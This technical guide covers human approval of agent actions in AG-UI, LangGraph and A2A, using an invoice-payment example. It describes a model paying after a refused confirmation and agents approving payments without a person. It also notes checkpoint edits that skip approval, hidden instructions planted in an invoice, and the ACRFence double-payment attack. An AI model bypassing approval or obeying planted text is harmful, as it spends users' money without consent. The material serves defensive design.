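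A run can end in "success" while some tool calls still lack results. Agents should list those calls in `pendingToolCallIds` but don't have to, and when it's missing the host has to work out which they are. Under AG-UI's rules, a tool's result arrives with a new run, and nothing waits while the host runs the tool. Microsoft's *Frontend Tools* documentation describes the server as waiting, though the user may not notice a difference.

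The operator's code can raise an interrupt for every transfer, but a frontend tool runs only if the model calls it. CopilotKit accordingly offers a separate component, `useHumanInTheLoop`, for pauses that the model initiates. If `transfer_funds` runs on the agent's server, the model can pay the supplier without calling `confirmAction`, or call it, receive a refusal and pay anyway. `confirmAction` is therefore fine for checking what the user wants, but it shouldn't be the only protection against an unwanted payment.

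The operator can get much stronger protection by making the payment a frontend tool. The agent can then only propose the transfer, and the host makes it, so the user depends on the host's code instead of the agent's. AG-UI advises hosts to get the user's consent before running any tool with side effects, and forbids them to present a call as approved by the user when it wasn't. It acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce these principles. A dishonest or badly written host could run the payment without asking the user.

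### From the first proposal to version 1.0

AG-UI's rules for interrupts have changed quickly. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal* allowed only one question per run, with a free-form payload and an optional ID. It had no statuses and only three short rules, so two pending payments would have had to share one question. The July 2026 documentation added the list of questions, the statuses and most of the rules above. The September draft of version 1.0 then changed several of them:

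| Situation | July 2026 documentation | September 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An answer names a question the agent doesn't recognise | The agent reports an error | The run should continue without that answer, with a warning |
| An open question has no answer or cancellation | The agent reports an error | The input fails before the run starts |
| A question has expired | The host can't send an answer | The host can't answer it but has to cancel it |
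| The `reason` field | Three standard values, plus custom ones | Any text |

The change for unrecognised questions is the most debatable. Suppose the agent's server loses its saved data overnight and the user then approves the payment. Under the July rule, the host receives an error and can tell the user that the approval failed. Under the draft, the agent starts a run without the approval. If the agent's code still requires approval for every transfer, the payment can't go through, but the user may think it has unless the host displays the warning.

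Under the July rule, if the host sends the same approval twice, the second copy may arrive after the agent has closed the question, and the user could see an error about a payment that succeeded. The draft avoids failing a run because of an answer the agent never asked for. AG-UI now applies the same principle to other unfamiliar input, so an older agent can still work with a newer host. For payments, though, an error seems safer than a warning the user might never see.

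The September text carried a notice that it was unratified and its wording could still change. AG-UI has since released version 1.0, which its *Key Changes* page lists as the current release. AG-UI describes the specification as stable and frozen. A draft of version 1.1 exists, but neither of its two additions so far concerns interrupts.

The release left some confusion because AG-UI's guide to interrupts, which is separate from the specification, still tells agents to report an error when they don't recognise a question. Developers may reasonably follow either document, so a host should handle both responses. It should wait for the tool's result before telling the user that the supplier has received the money.

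### Agents that still use the older event

Before AG-UI had an `interrupt` outcome, its LangGraph integration signaled a pause with a custom event, `on_interrupt`, and it still does so by default. The integration accepts answers in the standard format, but according to AG-UI, it sends the `interrupt` outcome only if the developer turns on `emit_interrupt_outcome`. This setting is off by default because hosts that resume LangGraph in the older way stop resuming when they receive the new outcome.

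The Strands integration and TanStack's AI library already send the standard outcome. In an example from TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, the user asks the model to send 20 to someone called Ada. The run ends with an interrupt, and the transfer waits until the user approves or rejects it.

A host that handles only the standard form would miss the default LangGraph agent's question. It would receive a custom event it has no code for, followed by a `RUN_FINISHED` event that counts as success. LangGraph would still be holding the $500 transfer, but the agent would appear to the user to have finished.

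An older host may also fail to show the user a question, because it drops an outcome it doesn't recognise, and a missing outcome means success. This can happen even though AG-UI describes version 1.0 as compatible with earlier versions in both directions.

CopilotKit's `useInterrupt` handles both forms. It is a hook, a function that developers call inside components built with React, a popular library for web interfaces. The developer supplies the component that displays the question, and the hook supplies two functions for its buttons, `resolve()` and `cancel()`. What they do depends on which form the agent used:

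| | Standard outcome | Older `on_interrupt` event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the host finds the question | In standard fields such as `interrupt.message` | In `event.value`, in whatever format the agent uses |
| What `resolve()` does | Sends the answer in the `resume` list | Sends the answer in `forwardedProps`, a field for application-specific data |
| What `cancel()` does | Sends the status `cancelled` | Closes the question without sending anything |

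If both forms appear in one run, the hook uses the standard one. It waits until the run has ended before showing a question, so a connection that fails halfway doesn't leave the user looking at a question from a run that never paused. If there are several questions, the hook starts the new run only once it has an answer to each. In the example with two suppliers, clicking "approve" for A sends nothing until the user has also dealt with B, and the screen should make that clear. If a question has expired, the hook logs an error and clears the question. The user may just see it disappear unless the host's developer adds an explanation.

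The difference in `cancel()` matters most for a payment. CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input* explains that with the older event, the agent never receives a response when `cancel()` is called. A user who clicks "Cancel" may believe they have told the agent not to pay, but the transfer is still waiting for an answer in LangGraph under the same thread ID. If the agent uses the older event, the host's developer should make the button call `resolve()` with an explicit refusal that the agent's code recognises.

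## How can a user edit the state an agent is working from?

If a user corrects the amount to $450 when approving the transfer, the invoice record stays at $500. To fix the record, the user has to edit the agent's state.

In AG-UI, the host and the agent each hold a copy of the state and exchange it while the agent runs, so an edit made at the wrong moment can be lost. LangGraph lets a developer's code edit a saved checkpoint directly. This is more dependable, but anyone who can edit a checkpoint can also skip an approval.

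### Snapshots and patches

Shared state can be any JSON value, such as a plan, a form or a draft. For the invoice it might look like this:

```json
{
  "invoice": { "supplier": "Acme Ltd", "amount": 500, "status": "reading" },
  "notes": []
}
```

AG-UI's *State* gives the agent two events for updating the host's copy. A `STATE_SNAPSHOT` contains the whole value, and the host must replace its copy without merging. A `STATE_DELTA` contains only the changes, written as a JSON Patch, a standard format for listing edits to a JSON document. This one marks the invoice as checked and adds a note:

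```json
{
  "type": "STATE_DELTA",
  "delta": [
    { "op": "replace", "path": "/invoice/status", "value": "checked" },
    { "op": "add", "path": "/notes/-", "value": "Matches our order" }
  ]
}
```

The path shows where each change goes, and `/notes/-` means the end of the list of notes. The standard, Bryan and Nottingham's *JSON Patch* (2013), defines six operations (add, remove, replace, move, copy and test), which the receiving program applies in order. If any operation fails, none of the patch takes effect. For example, if the host's copy had no `notes` list, the second operation would fail and the status would stay at "reading".

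The effect of a failure depends on its cause. According to AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas*, an operation with a missing path is malformed, which is a fatal error. If the patch is well formed but doesn't fit the host's copy, the host must give a warning and may continue with the old value. The host drops any operation whose name it doesn't recognise and applies the rest, so a patch can still take partial effect.

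After a failed patch, the two copies may differ, and later patches may fail too. A new snapshot fixes this, and the agent should send one whenever it can't be sure that the copies match. But the agent may not find out about the failure, because the warning appears on the host's side. In the code shown in AG-UI's *State Management*, the warning goes to a log that few users open. *State Management* also says that the host can request a new snapshot, but the protocol has no message for doing so during a run.

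### Is shared state "bidirectional"?

During an AG-UI run, state changes travel only from the agent to the host. The host sends its current value back in the `state` field of the next run's input. AG-UI's guide describes shared state as a "bidirectional communication channel" that updates in real time, but it is bidirectional only across runs. AG-UI requires the agent to compute its patches from the value the host sent until the agent sends a snapshot of its own. If the host leaves the field out, the agent starts from an empty object.

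In CopilotKit, the agent reads a user's edit on its next run, according to the developer documentation, *Shared State*. A developer who wants the new value used right away has to start that run in code. If a user drags a slider halfway through a run, the screen changes immediately, but the agent keeps working from the old value. CopilotKit's product page, *Shared state between agent and user*, describes the agent seeing the slider change, with writes from either side travelling as `STATE_DELTA` events, but AG-UI doesn't allow a host to send those events.

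### How an edit gets lost

Suppose the agent is checking the invoice when the user remembers the discount:

1. The run starts with an amount of 500 in both copies.
2. The user changes the amount to 450 in the host's invoice form. The host updates its own copy but can't send the change to the agent yet.
3. The agent finishes checking the invoice. It sends a `STATE_SNAPSHOT` with the status "checked" and the amount it has been using, 500.
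4. The host has to replace its whole copy, so the form goes back to 500.
5. The run ends. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the input for the new run contains an amount of 500.

Both sides followed the rules, so nobody gets an error message. The agent's logs don't include the 450 because the agent never received it. Unless the user looks at the form again, they will probably learn about the mistake from their bank statement.

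A different event at the third step could have saved the edit:

| What the agent sends after the user's edit | Amount in the host's copy | What else happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patch that changes only the status | 450 | The edit goes out with the next run |
| A patch that sets the amount to 500 | 500 | The edit is gone |
| A patch that changes the status after testing that the amount is still 500 | 450 | The host drops the patch, so the status is out of date |
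| A snapshot containing 500 | 500 | The edit is gone |

The user can't tell which of these the agent will send. The agent's developer made that choice, perhaps only to save bandwidth.

The `test` operation checks a value without changing it. If an agent puts `{ "op": "test", "path": "/invoice/amount", "value": 500 }` at the start of a patch and the user has changed the amount, the test fails and the host discards the whole patch. But this protects the edit only until the next snapshot, which the host must adopt even if it skipped earlier patches.

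Patches identify list items by position, so they can change the wrong item if the user edits the list during a run. If the user deletes the first of three invoices, a patch meant to mark the second as paid (`/invoices/1`, since counting starts at zero) will instead mark the one that was third. The host gives no warning because the patch applies without an error.

A correction typed into the chat can also be lost. AG-UI has a separate snapshot for the conversation, which matches messages by ID. If the host adds the user's new message during a run and the agent then sends a snapshot without it, the host has to drop the message. It's better for the host to hold the message until the next run.

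The safest time to edit the state is between runs, including while the agent is paused at an interrupt. The run has ended, so no snapshot can arrive and overwrite the edit, and the edit is sent with the user's answer. The pending transfer still has its own amount, which the user has to change separately. The agent's side also has to use the state it receives. If it loads a checkpoint containing 500 and sends that back as a snapshot, the edit is lost.

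### What products do about it

The simplest protection is to prevent editing during a run. *Agent state*, part of the documentation for assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, warns that the host's edits are "not a live channel" into a run in progress. Its sample code disables the edit button while the agent is running but doesn't lock the function behind it, so a developer who adds a text box has to remember to disable that too. Locking also gets annoying in long runs, because a user who spots a wrong figure early has to wait to correct it.

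A host could instead keep the user's edits in a separate list and reapply them after the run ends. If the agent changed the same field in the meantime, the host could show both values and ask the user which is right. This seems compatible with AG-UI's rules, because the host would still adopt every snapshot as it arrived.

CopilotKit reduces conflicts by letting developers decide who may write each piece of state:

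| Who can write | Who can read | Example for the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the host | Both | The discount the user has agreed with the supplier |
| Only the agent | Both | Progress in checking the invoice |
| Both | Both | A draft email to the supplier |

If only one side can write to a field, the other can't overwrite its changes. This works well for the discount and the progress report, but it doesn't help with the draft email, which both the user and the agent need to edit.

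Saving one field can also erase another. In CopilotKit's example, a sidebar saves the user's preferences, and its code includes a copy of the agent's notes in each save so that they aren't erased. If the developer left the notes out, changing a preference would delete them. If the sidebar's copy were out of date, saving would replace the current notes with old ones.

Microsoft's *State Management with AG-UI* describes predictive updates, a feature of the company's Agent Framework. The server copies a tool call's arguments into the shared state while the model is still writing them, so a draft email would appear on screen bit by bit before the tool runs. When the tool finishes, the server sends a snapshot of the final version. If the developer turns on confirmation, the agent asks for approval before running the tool, and a refusal discards the predicted changes.

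Showing an agent's changes while it is still writing them makes the screen feel faster, but that is a bad time for a user to edit anything. In Microsoft's example, an agent writes a recipe, and each patch replaces the entire recipe with a slightly longer version. A user who fixed a typo in the title would lose the fix with the next patch.

The same example can also lose edits when nobody else is writing to the state, because its tool requires the model to write out the complete object even for a small change. In the invoice case, the model would receive a state containing 450 and a conversation that mentions $500, and it could copy the wrong figure. Microsoft's sample prompt includes instructions to keep all existing data and never delete any, but the tool doesn't check whether the model complies. The rule against deletion is also awkward for a user who wants an ingredient removed.

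None of these is real conflict handling, which would detect when both sides had changed the same value and resolve the conflict. AG-UI's guide leaves this to developers. Microsoft lists collaborative editing as a use for shared state but doesn't describe what happens when two people change the same field.

The usual solution, which predates AI agents, is to send a version tag with each edit. An example JSON Patch request published by the internet standards body IETF includes one in its `If-Match` header. The server applies the patch only if its copy still has that version. Otherwise the sender has to fetch the new copy and reconsider the edit. AG-UI doesn't define a version tag for its state events, although a developer could add a version number to the state and check it in their own code.

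Cloudflare, which runs servers for other companies' applications, has a better starting point for such a check. Its *Store and sync state* describes agents that sync state over an open connection to each client rather than through AG-UI. A client can send an edit at any time, so the state really is bidirectional. Before storing the edit, the agent runs a function called `validateStateChange`, which can reject it. Cloudflare's example uses this to stop players from changing a game's status. A developer could also use it to reject edits based on an old version, but would have to write that check. Without one, each write replaces the whole value, even if another client has changed it since.

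Some shared-document editors go further and merge simultaneous changes with data structures called CRDTs (conflict-free replicated data types). According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, these guarantee little more than that everyone sees the same version. That is very useful when a user and an agent are writing different paragraphs. But if the user enters 450 while the agent writes 500, only one value can be kept, and a merge rule has no information about the discount. For a payment, the host should ask the user which amount to keep.

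### Editing a checkpoint in LangGraph

LangGraph's `update_state` edits the agent's saved state without going through the host's copy. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that the call leaves the old checkpoint as it was and saves a new one that branches from it. Continuing from an edited copy of an earlier checkpoint is called forking:

```python
history = list(graph.get_state_history(config))
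before = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("propose_payment",))

fork = graph.update_state(
    before.config,
    {"amount": 450},
    as_node="read_invoice",
)
graph.invoke(None, fork)
```

This code finds the checkpoint just before the agent proposed the payment, changes the amount and continues from there. LangGraph doesn't read the invoice again, but it reruns every later node, so the model proposes a new transfer using the corrected record. Any interrupt after that point pauses the run again and waits for a new answer, so an approval of $500 doesn't carry over to the new amount.

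If the agent asks about the payee and then the amount in separate nodes, a developer can fork from a checkpoint between the two questions and keep the user's answer about the payee. By default, though, LangGraph treats a graph running inside another graph as a single step, so a fork has to restart the whole inner graph.

The caller also has to specify which checkpoint to edit, because `update_state` otherwise applies to the latest one. *Restoring to checkpoint doesn't resume from node of checkpoint*, a post by the developer sasharosca on LangChain's forum, describes an edit that changed the values, but the next step was taken from the end of the thread. In the accounting agent, a mistake like this could put 450 in the record while the agent continued from a point after the payment.

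LangGraph treats an edit to the state as if one of the graph's nodes had produced it. If a field has a reducer, a function that combines old and new values, the reducer applies to the edit too. If the reducer adds new values to a list, a corrected note would appear alongside the wrong one instead of replacing it.

The node an edit is attributed to also determines what runs next. LangGraph can usually infer this node, but the caller can set it with `as_node`, as the code above does. LangChain suggests naming a later node to skip the ones before it, which is useful in testing but dangerous in an accounting application. If a fixed edge leads from an approval node to `pay`, an edit attributed to the approval node makes the agent run `pay` next without asking anyone for approval. Even if `pay` first checks a field called `approved`, the same call can set that field to true.

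LangChain offers the same call to remote programs through its server API. An operator who wants users to correct invoices shouldn't let the host make this call freely. A small function on the server that changes only the amount and always continues from the same node would be much safer.

### Why forking can't undo an email

Forking changes an agent's records but doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken. Say the agent read the invoice, emailed the supplier to promise $500 and then proposed the payment. The user wants to change the amount to $450. If the user forks from before the email, the email node runs again and the supplier gets a second email promising $450. If the user forks from after it, LangGraph doesn't send another email, and the supplier still expects $500. Neither fork removes the first email, so somebody has to send a correction.

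The unique reference that protects a payment against accidental repeats can't correct the amount after a fork. If the agent has already paid a supplier $500 and the fork pays $450 under a new reference, the supplier ends up with $950. If the fork reuses the old reference, the bank ignores the payment as a repeat and the supplier keeps $500. The user needs a $50 refund, which is a new action. A host that offers forking should list the emails the agent has sent and the payments it has made since the chosen checkpoint.

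*ACRFence* (2026) shows how an attacker could exploit differences between the agent's records and what has happened in the outside world. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, who controls a service that the agent then calls to confirm receipt. Bob's service returns a malformed response, which crashes the agent after the money has gone. The restored agent tries the transfer again, but the model generates a different reference, so the bank accepts it as a new payment. Making the model's output as predictable as possible doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences on the hardware can still change the text. Ordinary code should create the reference and save it before the first attempt. The paper surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed each tool call would take effect exactly once.

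### An edit matters only if something reads it

An edit that reaches the agent changes its behaviour only if the agent's code uses the edited value or puts it into the model's prompt. If a user changes a payment from $500 to $450, a `pay` node that takes the amount from the state will send $450, but one that takes it from the model's original tool call will still send $500.

AG-UI has no rule that the agent should show `state` to the model, so an agent could follow the protocol, receive the corrected amount and never pass it to the model. The protocol does have such a rule for everything in `context`, a separate field in the run input for background information.

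Frameworks pass the state to the model in different ways. Microsoft's framework adds the current state to the prompt as a system message. CopilotKit's built-in agent also adds it to the prompt, but only if the state isn't empty, so CopilotKit advises developers to supply a starting value. In CopilotKit's sidebar example, the developer's own middleware copies the user's preferences into the prompt. If the developer adds a field to the sidebar but not to the middleware, the model won't receive the user's changes to that field.

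A model that receives the new value may still be confused by an older conversation that repeatedly mentions $500. CopilotKit suggests adding a message that tells the model what has changed before starting the next run. The message can also give the reason for the change. For the invoice, the host could write that the user reduced the amount to $450 because of a discount.

### Trust and secrets

AG-UI's specification calls state events "remote writes into application state" and requires the host to validate their contents before acting on them. For example, a supplier could hide instructions to the model in an invoice, and the model might then write a malicious link into the shared state. The host shouldn't open a link or grant a permission just because it appears in the state.

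The agent's server should be equally careful with the state it gets back, because the state passes through the host between runs and anyone who controls the host can alter it. If the state includes the user's spending limit, a modified host could raise the limit from $400 to $40,000. Removing the field from the form doesn't prevent this, so the server has to take the limit from its own records and ignore the returned value.

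Microsoft's framework puts the state in a system message, which normally carries the operator's instructions. A note that a user types into the invoice form could therefore carry more authority with the model than the same words in the chat.

Shared state is also a poor place to record approvals because it persists between runs. If an `approved` field stays true after one payment, the next payment could go through without a new approval. The answer to an AG-UI interrupt, by contrast, identifies the question it answers.

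Finally, AG-UI advises agents to keep secrets out of the state, because it travels to the host and back on every run. A bank password would be readable in the browser's developer tools even if no form displayed it. The accounting agent should keep the password on its server and put only an account label, such as "main account", in the shared state.

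## How does a request for input pass between agents in A2A?

If the accounting agent hands the payment to an agent run by a payments company, the two agents exchange questions and answers over A2A. But A2A only requires an answer from the client, the program or agent that sent the request, and the client might answer without asking a person.

### The states of a task

An agent that receives a request can reply straight away with a message, or it can create a task, which has its own ID and a current state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data format, lists nine states. One is a placeholder for an unknown state, and Ghumare sorts the other eight into three groups:

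| Group | States | What the client can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | `SUBMITTED`, `WORKING` | Wait or follow the progress |
| Interrupted | `INPUT_REQUIRED`, `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Supply what the agent needs, or refuse |
| Terminal | `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED`, `REJECTED` | Read the result |

In messages, each state's name starts with `TASK_STATE_`. Unlike an AG-UI run, an interrupted A2A task stays open and can continue through any number of questions under the same ID. A task in a terminal state can't restart, and sending it another message causes an error.

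`REJECTED` means that the remote agent has decided not to do the work, perhaps because the payments company doesn't serve the supplier's country. A2A has no state for a refusal by the user. If the user turns down the payment, the payment agent might cancel the task, or mark it as completed and report that it made no payment. The accounting agent therefore shouldn't treat `COMPLETED` as proof that the supplier has the money.

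### A question and its answer

The accounting agent asks the payment agent to pay Acme Ltd $450. The payment agent needs to know which account to use, so it returns this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-31",
    "contextId": "acme-invoice",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Which account should the $450 come from?" }]
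      }
    }
  }
}
```

The accounting agent gets the answer from the user and sends a new message with the same task ID:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-3",
    "taskId": "task-31",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "The main account" }]
  }
}
```

The payment agent then continues and may ask something else before it finishes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* illustrates the same exchange with a flight booking, in which the agent has to ask where the user is flying from and to.

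The reply must include the task ID. The `contextId` only groups related tasks into one conversation, and a message with a `contextId` but no task ID can start a new task. The payment agent would then receive "The main account" as a new request, while the original payment was still waiting.

By default, the client's call returns when the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, so the client receives the question in the response to its request. The specification is inconsistent about this default. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate return, but its list of settings makes waiting the default unless the client sets `returnImmediately`. Google Cloud's reference also gives waiting as the default. A client should check the state in every response, because a task returned as `WORKING` may still produce a question.

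An answer in A2A identifies the task but not the question it responds to. Suppose the payment agent asks whether it has the right payee, the user says yes, and the connection drops. The client resends the "yes", but the agent has already received the first copy and asked whether to pay now, so it could take the second copy as approval to pay. The specification lets agents use the `messageId` to detect duplicates but doesn't require them to. AG-UI's answers are safer in this case because each one identifies its question.

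The client should also keep its own record of the remote agent's question and the user's answer. While the task is waiting, the client can fetch the question again from the task's status. Afterwards, the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and it may keep neither the question nor the answer.

### Asking for more than free text

In A2A, the question is a message made of text, files, links or structured data. The core protocol has no equivalent of AG-UI's `responseSchema`, so the host may have nothing to display except a sentence and a text box. This is fine for "Where would you like to fly?", but if a user types "450, but not before Friday", the payment agent's model has to interpret both the amount and the date.

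Extensions can add the missing structure. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, a published description of the agent, and the client names the ones it wants to use. The A2A Project's guide describes "profile extensions", which can require every message to contain structured data following a particular schema. The payments company could use one to define an approval form with an amount and an account. If it marked the extension as required, its agent would return an error to any client that didn't declare support for it.

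### What happens when a task needs authorization

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses `AUTH_REQUIRED` more broadly than Google Cloud's reference, which describes it as meaning that authentication is required. The specification's examples are an agent that needs an access token to call another service and one that needs human approval before a destructive action. It calls whatever the agent receives in return a "credential", so a manager's approval of a payment is also a credential.

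For the invoice, the process could go like this:

1. The payment agent moves the task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. Its status message explains that paying Acme Ltd $450 needs approval.
2. The accounting agent has to deal with the request. It can provide the authorization itself, contact a person or another service, or send a message to correct or refuse the request.
3. The payments company sends the user a link to its own approval page, where the user signs in and approves. The credential reaches the payment agent outside A2A, which is the normal arrangement.
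4. The payment agent can then continue immediately, without any further message from the accounting agent.

The last step can leave the user's screen out of date. The accounting agent's original call returned when the task was interrupted, so the agent may have no open connection to the payment agent. The screen could still show "waiting for approval" after the payment has gone through. To avoid this, the accounting agent should subscribe to the task's updates, register a web address for notifications or check the task regularly.

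Refusing can also be harder than it looks. Agents should accept messages while a task is in `AUTH_REQUIRED`, but they don't have to. If the payment agent doesn't accept them, the user may have to cancel the task or leave the request unanswered. A user who approves on the payments company's page and then types "no, wait" into the accounting application may be too late.

By default, A2A keeps credentials out of its messages because every agent that relays a message could read the credentials in it, but the two sides can agree to include them. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a gateway policy that accepts an access token inside a message, using a message format from before version 1.0. The specification recommends tying such a credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting anything sensitive.

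A2A doesn't define how much an approval covers. For example, it doesn't specify whether the payment agent can rely on a user's approval of $450 when the accounting agent later asks for another $50 on the same task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes a working draft of the specification under which moving to `AUTH_REQUIRED` doesn't authorize anything by itself. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that a credential covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's own implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that. The payments company could therefore decide that one approval covers both payments, and the user might not find out until the second has gone through.

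A developer could avoid most of this by asking "Pay Acme Ltd $450?" through `INPUT_REQUIRED` and accepting a typed "yes". But the payment agent then has only the client's message as evidence of approval, which is weak when there are other agents between the payment agent and the user.

### A chain of three agents

Suppose the user's assistant gives the Acme invoice to a purchasing agent, which checks the order and asks a payment agent to pay. Task A is between the assistant and the purchasing agent, and task B is between the purchasing agent and the payment agent. The invoice still shows $500, and the discount appears only in the user's conversation with the assistant.

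1. The payment agent moves task B to `AUTH_REQUIRED` with the message "Paying Acme Ltd $500 needs approval."
2. The purchasing agent receives this as task B's client. It moves task A to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and writes a status message of its own.
3. The assistant receives that message as task A's client and puts the question to the user.
4. The user notices the amount and asks for $450. The assistant sends the correction on task A, and the purchasing agent sends it on task B.
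5. The payment agent asks for approval of $450, and the new request climbs the chain in the same way.
6. The user approves on the payments company's page. The payment agent pays and completes task B.
7. The purchasing agent, which has been following task B, completes task A. The assistant tells the user.

The specification sets out this forwarding for authorization requests. Developers can forward an `INPUT_REQUIRED` question in the same way.

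Each agent that passes the request up toward the user writes its own version of it. If the purchasing agent shortened it to "Acme payment needs approval", the user would never see the $500. Under the specification, each agent should explain what authorization it needs, but it doesn't have to keep the original wording or amount.

The purchasing agent and the assistant could also answer without passing the request on. Sometimes the user would want them to:

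| Agent | A question it could reasonably answer | A question it could answer wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing agent | "What is the order number?", from the order | "Is $500 correct?", from an invoice that doesn't show the discount |
| Assistant | "Which account?", if the user has chosen a default | "Is this payment approved?", because the user said "deal with this invoice" |

The payment agent can't tell from the message who answered. The answer has the role `ROLE_USER`, which Google Cloud's reference defines as "from the client to the server", whether the user typed "approved" or the purchasing agent's model generated it. The payment agent has to authenticate each request, so it can identify the client that sent the answer, but it can't tell whether a person made the decision.

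The best protection is for the payment agent to accept approval only through a page where an authorised person signs in. The other two agents then can't approve the payment by sending a message, although an assistant that controls the user's browser might still be able to press the approval button on that page.

An approval page of this kind may show "$500 to Acme Ltd" without the conversation about the discount. AGNTCY argues that the approver needs to see both the requested action and the goal they originally delegated. In its example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has become slow and to fix it if that's safe. A specialist agent further down the chain asks to restart the payments service. The request passes up through both tasks, so the engineer can judge the restart against the original problem.

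Parts of that example don't exist yet. AGNTCY's software can already stop a tool call and send a notification to a person's registered device, but that approval has a short time limit, and nothing yet connects it to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. There is also no agreed format for an approval that is valid only for one action within one task. AGNTCY is still specifying a format, and the A2A Project started its own experimental extension, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), in May 2026.

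### What the client can't see or change

The payments company has good reasons to keep its agent opaque. If outsiders could edit its agent's pending actions, they might be able to get around its fraud checks. But the user loses most of the control that they had over their own agent:

| With the accounting agent | With the remote payment agent |
| --- | --- |
| Read the pending call's actual arguments | Read whatever description the agent provides |
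| Change $500 to $450 in the call | Ask the agent to change it |
| Correct the invoice record | Send a correction and hope the agent uses it |
| Fork from an earlier checkpoint | Start a new task |

An A2A task contains a status, a history, results and optional extra data, but it has no standard field for the pending action. If the payment agent's message gives the amount as $450 but its tool call contains $500, the client has no tool-call events to check the message against, whereas an AG-UI host would.

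The client's request has the same limitation. As AGNTCY points out, a message has no field for the operation the client wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. An operator can write a rule that every call to `transfer_funds` needs approval, but the message "Please settle up with Acme" contains no tool name for the rule to match. The operator has to enforce the rule at the tool, on the payments company's side.

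AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation it wants and what that operation may affect. The accounting agent could declare a payment to Acme Ltd, and the payment agent could then refuse to pay anybody else under that request. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, so that a client couldn't use it to give itself new ones. AGNTCY presented this as an illustration in August 2026, when no such extension was registered.

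Google's *A2A Extensions* describes another extension, for traceability, that gives the client a structured log of the remote agent's steps. The log is useful for finding out why a payment went wrong, but the remote agent writes it, and the client can't use it to change a pending action.

### Showing a remote question to a local user

The client's developer has to connect a remote agent's question to something the user can see. *Advanced*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes a function, `hitl_hook`, that does this. When the remote task reaches `INPUT_REQUIRED`, AG2 calls the hook on the local agent, sends the hook's answer to the remote agent and continues the same turn. The remote agent can ask several times before the local agent returns its final reply.

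AG2's sample hook displays the fixed text `server asks input>` and then reads a line from the terminal. To use it in the accounting application, a developer would need to replace that text with the actual question and the terminal with a form. AG2 waits for the hook indefinitely unless the developer sets a time limit.

The hook only has to return text, so a developer could write one that gets the answer from a language model or always returns "yes". The remote agent would receive an ordinary reply either way.

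AG2 handles `AUTH_REQUIRED` differently. It raises an error and groups it with the errors for failed and rejected tasks, although A2A counts the state as an interruption. The documentation's advice is to apply the credentials and retry, which could cause a double payment. Suppose the user approves on the payments company's page and the payment agent continues the original task, as A2A allows. If the accounting application treats the error as a failure and retries with a new task, the payment agent may pay Acme again. The application should check the original task before retrying.

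To show a remote question in an AG-UI application, the accounting agent can translate between the two protocols. When the payment agent returns `INPUT_REQUIRED`, the accounting agent saves the task ID and ends its own run with an AG-UI interrupt. After the user answers, the accounting agent starts a new run and sends the answer on the saved task. Some of the interrupt's fields have no source in core A2A:

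| AG-UI field | Where the accounting agent can get it |
| --- | --- |
| `id` | It creates one and stores it with the A2A task ID |
| `reason` | `input_required`, or `confirmation` for a yes-or-no question |
| `message` | The text of the remote agent's status message |
| `responseSchema` | An extension, or a simple text field |
| `expiresAt` | An extension, or nothing |

`AUTH_REQUIRED` needs more care, because the payment agent may continue before the user responds to the AG-UI question. The accounting agent has to keep following the remote task while its own run is paused. When the user answers, the accounting agent should check that the payment is still waiting before passing on a correction.

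A2UI is a format for describing interface components. Its A2A extension lets a remote agent send components as structured data, so the payment agent could send a form with an amount box instead of a sentence. The client can tell the agent which versions and sets of components it supports. A form is better for the user, but it also lets the payments company design part of the accounting application's screen. If the form has no box for changing the amount, the accounting application's developer has to add another way to ask for $450.

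### Where A2A stands now

The A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare, and released 1.0.1 in May. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported on 17 August that the protocol had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and describes production uses in finance, supply chains and phones. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its operating system's assistant to agents inside apps.

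Old and new versions of A2A still coexist, partly because the libraries were updated later than the specification. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript library reached 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the specification. Version 1.0 also renamed the states, so code that checks for the older `input-required` won't match `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and could miss a question. Clients have to include the version in each request, because agents otherwise assume version 0.3.

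Payments may get their own approval rules. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works alongside A2A and handles payment authorization. A payments company that adopted both could use A2A to pass the request between agents and AP2 to show that someone had authorized the $450.

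## Where is a paused run kept, and what can go wrong before it resumes?

If the user goes home without answering the question about Acme's invoice, the pending $500 transfer has to be saved somewhere until morning. LangGraph saves it as a checkpoint in the operator's database. Other toolkits keep it in the application, in the user's browser or in a running process. Where it is kept determines who could change the payment overnight and whether the question survives a restart.

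| Design | Who holds the paused run | Who can alter it | If the server restarts | If the user changes device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint on the server | The operator | Anyone who can write to the operator's database | It survives in a database but not in memory | It works if the host can look up the question |
| Serialised run | The application | Anyone who can write to the application's storage | It survives if the application saved it | It works if the application saved it on a server |
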